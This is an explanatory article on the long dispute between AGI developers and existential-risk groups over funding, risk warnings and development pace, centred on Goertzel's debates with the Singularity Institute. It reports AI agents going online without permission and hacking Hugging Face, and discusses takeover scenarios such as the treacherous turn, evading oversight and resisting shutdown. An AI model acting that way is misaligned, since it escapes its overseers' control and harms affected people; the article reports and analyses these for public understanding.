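# The conflict between AGI developers and existential-risk organisations over funding, fear and the pace of AI development

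## Who the two sides are and what they accuse each other of

Developers of artificial general intelligence and existential-risk organisations have disagreed since about 2000 about whether to build very capable AI, how fast to build it, and how to talk in public about its dangers. The developers are companies and researchers. The existential-risk organisations are non-profits, with allies in universities, that think such systems could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Developers say these warnings scare off funders and lead to bad laws. The risk organisations say developers are racing ahead without knowing how to keep their systems safe.

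For most of that time, the argument stayed among specialists. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and his post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Terms and organisations

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. There are many other definitions, and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while press reports in December 2024 described a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that used a cruder test, $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose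 lead author Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0 to 100% on tests designed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that wording as inconsistent, arguing that human thinking is not general either. Because definitions differ, a founder raising money for "AGI" and a campaigner warning against it may have different systems in mind.

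Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them safer, and one experiment can do both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore proposes that anyone claiming a safety advance should measure whether the method also raises general performance, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. If it does, the balance between safety and capability may not have improved. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that companies have a reason to skip this check. Any stronger model scores better on a safety test that closely tracks general ability, so its maker can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. The two sides can therefore disagree about which of them is doing safety work.

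An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential-risk organisation is a non-profit whose main purpose is to reduce such risks.

| Body | Began | Usual sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential-risk organisations* | | |
| Singularity Institute (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | 2000 | Individual donors, many from the technology industry; foundation grants |
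| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 (closed 2024) | Research grants and private gifts |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Large gifts from technology and cryptocurrency fortunes |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Foundation grants |
| *AGI developers* | | |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Venture capital; since 2014 its owner, Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Donations at first; later Microsoft, other investors and customers |
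| Anthropic | 2021 | Private investors, among them Amazon and Google; customers |

Many of the foundation grants come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, its main patron is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy, the main foundation in this field, is now called Coefficient Giving.

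### Whether warnings drive money away or bring it in

AGI developers complain that talk of catastrophe scares funders away. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) gives an example in *AI Risk Skepticism*. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried it could harm the field's development and funding. The example shows that some researchers had this worry, but it isn't evidence that any funder read the paper, let alone withdrew.

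The worry has precedents in AI winters, periods when disappointment with AI leads to sharp cuts in research funding. The field's older members lived through one or two, depending on how they are counted. In the 1960s American AI depended on ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which paid a few well-connected laboratories without formal competitive review. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning assessment of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds for withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. The same year Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military use. The historian Thomas Haigh, in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, doubts that the cuts went far beyond the famous laboratories. He notes that membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

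Haigh has no such doubts about the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow job such as configuring a computer order, and found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The Pentagon's agency, renamed DARPA, had already abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle. A two-decade slump followed, he writes in the Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

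Before the collapse, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a backlash after which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI" and everyone hurriedly renames their projects. He was speaking at a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Another panellist, Roger Schank, described how the backlash could start. Large firms would set up AI groups with half-trained staff, the groups would disappoint, and the firms' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

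Sponsors left in both AI winters because researchers had promised too much or because Congress had changed the rules on military money, not because they feared AI. The winters explain why AI researchers worry about anything that might upset a funder, but they are poor evidence that warnings of danger drive funders away. If anything, they suggest that boosters' hype puts funding at risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI, drew that lesson from the 1980s in The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*, saying that investors who have believed the hype could all pull out at once.

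Other critics turn the builders' accusation around, arguing that warnings attract money because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. An editorial in Nature argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, many people saw it as fear marketing because the company was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The non-profits attract the same suspicion. In VentureBeat, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew attention to how MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and similar bodies get their funding. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) contains the reply that a think tank out to extract money from the public would hardly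 choose so narrow and unintuitive a subject and then study it for years, though this argument was stronger when the subject was obscure.

Both camps compare the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Yampolskiy likens AI developers to cigarette companies because their salaries and stock options give them reason to deny danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the two industries behave in opposite ways. Cigarette makers played down the harm, while AI executives advertise a future one, which he thinks draws attention away from harms happening now. His evidence is mostly about timing, and he has no evidence of coordination. Both comparisons can be fair only if they describe different companies or different years.

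Warnings about AI could repel one kind of funder and attract another. For example, a ministry might cut a university grant in the same month that investors double their stake in a laboratory. To test fairly whether warnings affect funding, researchers have to specify whose money they mean and compare how it moved after a warning with how it would have moved anyway.

### Whether the warnings go beyond the evidence

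Public fear of AI is older than any of the organisations in the table. Mitchell Waldrop, who covered the field for *Science*, told the 1984 panel that exaggerated fears were the counterpart of exaggerated expectations. He advised AI researchers to address what he called the Frankenstein issue early instead of dismissing it as neurotic.

People who warn about AI now put numbers on the risk, and Axios collected several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to start modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and deadlines, and nobody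 can derive them from past cases because there are none. One person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called such estimates gut feeling. Inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, but people outside may take it as a literal risk, one high enough to make them get off an aeroplane.

Sceptics such as Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, argue that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions and fails if any one of them is not met. Yampolskiy answers that the case for danger does not depend on a particular chain of accidents, because somebody could build a harmful system deliberately. That answers Shermer on whether AI can do serious damage, but it would take much more to show that AI could cause human extinction.

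The dispute extends to surveys of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critic complains that the survey group AI Impacts gave respondents vague scenarios, and the article notes that the group has taken money from Effective Altruism Funds.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, but people can check the steps towards it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not make humanity lose control. According to Axios's summary, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, all of which researchers can test for. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide carried by Texas Public Radio, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission,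 and that swarms of OpenAI's agents had together hacked the software platform Hugging Face. These incidents don't amount to loss of control over civilisation, but they make it harder to call the early steps imaginary.

### Whether delay costs more than it saves

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, argue on moral grounds that any slowdown will cause deaths the technology would have prevented. They add that if the United States slows down, China will win. They also suspect the motives of people who ask for rules, and usually accuse them of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules threaten small companies, which cannot absorb the cost.

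Supporters of delay argue that postponing AI's benefits is better than risking an irreversible loss. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without better alignment methods. Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies privately want to stop. In Fortune (2026), he said none of them can do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive.

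The two sides disagree about how likely AGI is to cause extinction and whether delay would reduce that risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people now alive, and counting every life equally, a year's delay would on average save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a year of safety research would help will readily accept the delay, while anyone who thinks the risk negligible will consider it a terrible mistake. Delay could also raise the risk if careful developers stop and careless ones do not. Researchers can use historical evidence to test only parts of this, namely whether earlier rules slowed research and whether companies that promised to slow down did so.

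### More than two camps

*Doomers and boosters*, an AFP guide published in The Standard in September 2026, describes three camps: people who warn about AI, accelerationists, and large companies that proceed with caution. NPR's guide from the same month includes more camps, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts six in American politics alone.

The accelerationists are a coalition. "Effective accelerationism" began in 2022 among anonymous accounts on X as a parody of effective altruism. *Forbes* later identified Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, as the person behind the best-known account. The "tech right" shares their enthusiasm and adds a nationalist aim, American dominance in AI. Its leading figures include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the former White House adviser David Sacks.

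Company leaders who worry about the risks are the hardest to assign to either side. Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, then co-founded a company that sells some of the most advanced AI systems. His critics call that hypocrisy. AFP places OpenAI in the cautious middle, yet its president, Greg Brockman, founded a super PAC with Andreessen and Horowitz to oppose candidates who favour regulation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

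The risk organisations are outside the companies, as are the academics who agree with them, such as Hinton. NPR separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly supply the money, but the distinction is blurry. NPR lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as an effective altruist, while Xataka calls him a rationalist, after the community that grew up around his blog LessWrong. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

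AI ethics researchers want more attention on harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The best known of them is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Another group treats AI as a "normal technology" and believes neither the utopian nor the catastrophic forecasts.

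Populists from both the left and the right joined the conflict late. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference to demand limits on AI. Sanders called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI altogether. Gage writes that left-wing populists see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself. A campaign-finance tracker nonetheless lists their committees as "pro-safety", alongside those of the safety groups.

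"Doomer" is the opponents' word for people who warn of AI catastrophe. NPR notes that rival factions use it derisively, though it has spread into ordinary headlines and a few of its targets have adopted it. *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a polemic published by The Dossier in September 2026, applies the word both to campaigners who want to halt AI development entirely and to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, is developing AI. It accuses Anthropic of using fear to promote its share offering, but concedes that most "doomers" sincerely believe what they say.

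## The Singularity Institute and Ben Goertzel's AGI project

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the oldest of the existential-risk organisations, started out on the developers' side. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, aged 20, to bring AI about faster. The "singularity" in its name is the moment when machines smarter than people begin to change the world faster than people can follow.

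In an online essay first written in 1996, Yudkowsky had explained why he expected such a moment. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who knew him in those years, quotes it at length in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015). The argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs as capable as human engineers take over the design work, their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months, and an endless series of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky's calculations pointed to 2021, but he added that "personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

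This is the simplest form of the argument for a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI through self-improvement. It leaves out everything that doesn't speed up when the designers do, such as building chip factories and waiting for experiments to finish. Yudkowsky later repudiated parts of the essay.

Yudkowsky had at first assumed that a mind far smarter than ours would work out what is right and act on it. Once he gave up that assumption, he thought it dangerous to hurry, because a machine could be brilliant and still have goals that leave no place for people. He proposed building Friendly AI, which is advanced AI designed in advance to keep goals that are good for people. Goertzel remembers him as more excited than frightened in the early years, and then as increasingly struck by how hard it would be to state exactly what "friendly to humans" means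 and to make a system keep that goal while it rewrites itself into something beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky also began to doubt that people reason well enough to solve either problem, and much of his later writing is about rationality.

By 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley, the institute was working on how to identify and manage the risks of AI. It still hoped to build the right kind of AGI before anyone else, which made it a rival to other AGI projects as well as a critic of them. Goertzel often heard its early supporters say that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to solve the Friendly AI problem.

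### The institute funds OpenCog, then stops

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. OpenCog combines several AI methods, including probabilistic reasoning and a component that learns small programs. Goertzel hoped that together they would produce a childlike mind that people could then teach.

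In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) describes without rancour how his role at the institute shrank. He had taken the title of Director of Research, but the only research he directed there was OpenCog. After Michael Vassar took over the leadership from Tyler Emerson, the institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. Goertzel later gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser, though the institute's website still listed him as Director of Research when his essay appeared.

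Goertzel does not say how much the institute paid, only that its help was instrumental in getting OpenCog started. So the people who warned about AGI were, for a time, among the few who would fund it. His account also gives some support to the builders' complaint about warnings. He thought the institute's own researchers avoided practical AGI work because they believed it was so dangerous. He did not blame that belief for the end of OpenCog's support, though it may well have played a part.

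Goertzel did not blame fear for his general shortage of money. On 10 October 2010 he published a budget on his blog of about $5 million a year, which covered 33 people at an average of $130,000 each, plus hardware and an office. He expected an "AGI toddler" in about five years, for $25 million in all, or $10 million if he hired more people abroad. He had already spoken to a fair number of people with that kind of money. Many respected the project but were not confident that it would work, and he thought an AI expert at their local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. He believed he needed a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik did for space flight. Others were also looking for patrons at the time, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and had made a proposal in 2009 for funding safe AGI.

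### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's budget post probably brought the institute's followers to his blog. Many of them told him that creating AGI without a proof of its friendliness was much the same as killing everybody, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One, who probably had no direct link to the institute, wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel received similar messages by email. He published his answer on 29 October.

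He did not deny the danger. In the worst case, he agreed, AGI could wipe out humanity, and he thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He objected to a much stronger claim, which he named the Scary Idea. According to this, anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design proved safe in advance is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. He had never seen a clear argument for it in writing, so he put one together from what people around the institute had told him:

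1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably Friendly design will very probably lead to a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

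Goertzel accepted that the conclusion makes sense if all four claims are true. He found only the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. Human values seemed fairly robust to him. They have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside the technology.

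Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He was more confident that, before that happened, a system would have to clearly show the general intelligence of a very clever human, and that it would reach that level gradually, giving people some warning. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end well. He thought the answer would depend on features of AGI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

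He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof of safety. A proof about a real machine has to assume some physics, and physicists revise their theories. "Friendliness" is too vague to write down as a mathematical goal. And a mind that runs on affordable hardware will probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. Goertzel had sketched his own design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals as it changed itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

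Goertzel instead proposed building early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. The experiments would produce a theory, and humanity would then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to stop dangerous technologies from going awry. The plan is safe only if the early systems cannot take off by themselves, which is the point in dispute. It also depends on somebody being able to enforce a pause once these systems exist. Goertzel worried that "nasty people" would use early systems for destruction, and he considered this a bigger danger than a hard takeoff.

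Finally, he argued that delaying AGI would cause deaths, because people die every day from diseases it could help to cure. He replied to the Holocaust comment that anyone who held back beneficial AGI over speculative fears was "killing my grandma". Accelerationists make much the same moral argument today. Goertzel added that unaided human minds may be unable to cope with the other technologies people are developing, in which case AGI would be humanity's best hope of surviving the century. If he was right, delaying AGI also risks extinction.

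### How far the conclusion depends on two probabilities

The Scary Idea says "highly likely", and a little arithmetic shows how much that demands. Leaving aside harm that needs no takeoff, such as the misuse that worried Goertzel, the chance of catastrophe from an AGI without a safety proof is:

chance of a hard takeoff × chance that a hard takeoff ends in catastrophe

The figures in this table are purely illustrative. They are not estimates by Goertzel or the institute.

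| Chance of a hard takeoff | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The product of two probabilities is never larger than either one, so anyone who thinks catastrophe by this route is more than 80% likely must put both probabilities above 80%. Moderate doubt about each is enough to rule out "highly likely", and Goertzel had at least moderate doubt about both.

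But moderate doubt still leaves a great deal of danger. Supposing again that AGI would prevent every death, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as it lost. If the risk is 6%, that means removing an eighth of it. If the risk is 0.5%, a full year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed all the danger, though a shorter delay might still be worthwhile. Goertzel declined to estimate either probability, so his essay gives good reason to reject the Scary Idea but no reason to think the risk is small enough to ignore.

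Goertzel's main complaint was that his critics treated a possible disaster as a likely one. Yudkowsky had accepted the distinction by 2016. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the blog Econlib (2016) that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to fear AI, since no creature is automatically nice. Caplan found it plausible that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, but only because many governments would make some that way on purpose. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he agreed "only probabilities matter".

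### Replies on LessWrong

Goertzel's essay prompted a long discussion on LessWrong, which many of the institute's supporters read. One reader thought he had misunderstood the argument about fragile values. In this reader's view, the main worry was that roughly human values are hard to install and that most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty, rather than that such values would drift later. Another compared AGI with ordinary software, which nearly always fails in situations that nobody has tested, and argued that a self-improving AGI would have to get the "not killing us all" part right from its first run. Letting the machine repair its own bugs would not help, this reader added, unless its standard for what counts as a bug already matched its makers'.

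Other readers attacked his hopes for empathy and upbringing. One pointed out that human psychopaths manage well enough without empathy. Another said that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and gave the example of tigers, which sometimes bite off the arm of a handler who has cared for them for years. These examples show that intelligence and good treatment do not guarantee kindness, but they are little evidence of how often an AGI that people had designed and taught would turn out unkind.

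The readers disagreed about whether the institute had ever stated its case properly. One found it odd that Goertzel had to construct the argument himself, because his version matched what this reader had been seeing on LessWrong. Another answered that if nobody could link to a well-structured statement of the argument, the institute should prioritise writing one. A third doubted that a complete proof of friendliness was feasible, since it would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself. This reader still wanted researchers to move in that direction, because AI researchers usually published everything and took no precautions.

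Some defended caution without claiming that disaster was likely. One argued that things with a 1% chance happen quite often, and that a 1% risk of extinction therefore deserves attention. Another mentioned a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which participants put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5%. Although people who chose to attend such a conference were probably more worried than most, their figure was still far below "highly likely".

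One commenter wrote that even if AI research does harm, a campaign to ban it could do more harm than good, because it would make bitter enemies of AI academics and companies, who have the greatest power to reduce the risk.

### Luke Muehlhauser's dialogues with two builders

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in September 2011, became its executive director, and took up Goertzel's complaint with him in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel's objection had grown stronger by then. He said the institute's leaders kept making the strong claim and then retreating from it, though he made clear that they had not written the nasty comments.

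Goertzel gave an example from 2010, when Anna Salamon of the institute spoke to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he recalled it, she told the students that superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody wanted to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human way of thinking, then raise it with care and make it part of society. Salamon then argued only that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with five other people from the institute.

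Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser more or less admitted that it was an intuition, writing that the idea was commonly held at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to try to formalise the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he still believed.

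He had already made a start in a paper with Salamon, which argued that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI may well follow, and that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with most of this and found the last part almost obvious, because "could" is a much weaker claim than "almost surely will". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) went further on one premise, drawing on moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to write down an AGI's values in advance, but it matters less to Goertzel, who expected an AGI to pick them up by living among people.

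Their second exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), focused on two ideas from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are true, an AGI could be dangerous without hating people. For example, an AGI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could take over everything it could use to do so.

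Goertzel accepted that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, but he wanted to know which combinations were likely in practice. He doubted that a superintelligence would stick to an idiotic goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, he argued, so real minds also run on processes that no goal directs, and such minds would tend to drift away from stupid goals. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system has a strong reason to keep its goals from drifting, because it will not achieve its present goals if it stops wanting them. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view, and neither man could point to a machine close to AGI as evidence.

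Goertzel closed by saying that both sides were relying mostly on intuition. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that it might. He thought the institute was in the same position with its fears. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while getting someone else's project banned takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This seems accurate as a description of politics, but it is a much weaker guide to what people ought to do, because a failed AGI project might harm people who never agreed to take part.

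Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, more bluntly rejected the institute's advice to slow down. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Muehlhauser repeated his and Salamon's recommendation that researchers accelerate work on AI safety and decelerate work on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI is a safe one. Wang called this wrong. He argued that an intelligent system has to adapt, that its goals change with its experience, and that no designer can fix them in advance. He therefore expected safety to come mainly from education, and he thought nobody could work out how to educate an AGI before knowing how to build one. He wrote that banning research because of imaginary risks damages humanity no less than risky research does.

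Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would apply the same argument, that safety requires more research, to making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier. Wang did not address the example, but answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow down. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might turn out to be incoherent, but he named work that could begin without an AGI, such as finding out what humans want. He complained that almost all the money for AGI was going into capabilities.

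A LessWrong reader criticised Wang's case, pointing out that if nobody can design a safe AGI, that may be a reason not to fund safety research, but not a reason to keep funding capability research. The reader added that people are terrible at educating children. Another objected that most children grow up to be average people, and that an AI as good as an average person would be good enough. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with vastly superhuman power.

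### What a small survey of AGI researchers found

Wang told Muehlhauser that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI, though this does not mean they all expected AGI to go well. In 2009 Goertzel, his father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington. They published the results as *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively engaged in AI research.

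The survey asked how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, from the US military or from a private company. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the respondents reached no consensus. According to a summary quoted in Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, four of them put the chance of such an outcome above 60%, whoever the developer was.

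The four pessimists made up 19% of the 21 respondents. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 40%. They were not, since people who go to AGI conferences tend to be optimistic about when AGI will arrive. A strongly negative outcome also need not mean extinction, and some of the four may have been among the respondents who did no AI research. The survey is still useful evidence against the idea that only outsiders thought AGI might end in disaster.

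The respondents also expected surprisingly little from more money. When the interviewers asked them to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, their predicted dates moved by only a few years, though some of them read the figure as $1 billion because of a typing error. If they were right, a funder who withheld money out of fear would have delayed AGI much less than Goertzel's budget suggests.

Some AGI developers took the institute's warnings seriously. Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, told AI developers at a conference in Oxford that they should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, repeated the remark in a conversation with the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of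 Friendly AI, because many AI developers he had talked to were unaware of it.

### Goertzel's answer to Bostrom, and his later work

At the end of 2012 the institute sold its name and the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, where AI founders and investors met. Early in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That year it published a book of Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson on hard takeoff (MIRI, 2013). Hanson doubted that a single AI project could suddenly outrun the rest of the world.

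Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the full-length case that Goertzel had asked for. In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. In 2015 he wrote that Bostrom had presented the idea more rigorously than anyone at the institute, though he did not think Bostrom's arguments were any stronger. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had expressed nearly all the book's big ideas first.

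Goertzel now accepted much of the argument. He tended to agree that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely way to reach it, and that their behaviour will be very hard to predict. He also tended to agree that an AGI free to modify itself will probably end up with different goals from those it started with, and partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He mostly disagreed with the last step, that such a superintelligence would quite likely end the human race. He suggested that it might instead go somewhere people cannot detect and leave them alone. That is possible, but he offered no more evidence for it than he had found for extinction.

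Much of the rest of Goertzel's critique is about Bostrom's wording. Goertzel complained that a "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%, and that nobody knows which. Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when, in Goertzel's view, he had shown only that doom was plausible. Goertzel compared the orthogonality thesis to the fact that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, which is possible in principle but worries nobody.

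Goertzel's most practical suggestion concerned what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel proposed that researchers could look for the conditions that produce such behaviour by experimenting on AIs well below human level. This would test part of the dispute, but a reassuring result would prove little, because a weak AI would also behave well in Bostrom's scenario.

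He was less sure than in 2010 about how much harm delay would do. It mattered a lot to him personally whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, because he could hope to be alive in 2030. He allowed that a few centuries might not matter much for humanity as a whole, but he did not find this fully convincing, because people might need AGI's help to survive that long.

Goertzel continued to work on AGI. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services, which has since backed Hyperon, a rebuilt version of OpenCog. MIRI's founder once wanted the singularity to come sooner, but the institute now calls for a halt to AGI development.

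## The 2015 dispute over whether warnings would dry up AI funding

Goertzel had been asking private patrons for a few million dollars, but in 2015 the dispute over warnings and money spread to Washington and concerned the whole field's budget. That December the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes pro-technology policies, nominated people who warned of an AI catastrophe for its annual "Luddite Award". Its president, Robert Atkinson, was unusually blunt in predicting that their campaign could dry up funding for AI research.

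### The open letter and the safety grants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking soon brought its subject to a much larger audience. In October, Musk told a symposium at MIT that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and that its developers were "summoning the demon". Hawking said later that year that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) quoted both remarks, as did many others.

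The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was much milder. It calls the potential benefits of AI huge and asks for research on how to reap them while avoiding the pitfalls, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. More than 70 people signed at first. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they included all three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers at Google and Microsoft, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking. AI developers and people worried about the risks could evidently sign the same text when it avoided alarming language. The total later passed 11,000.

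Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute a few days later. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his explanation that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. By his account, then, a public statement of concern had brought in money, although he was already worried and gave it only for safety.

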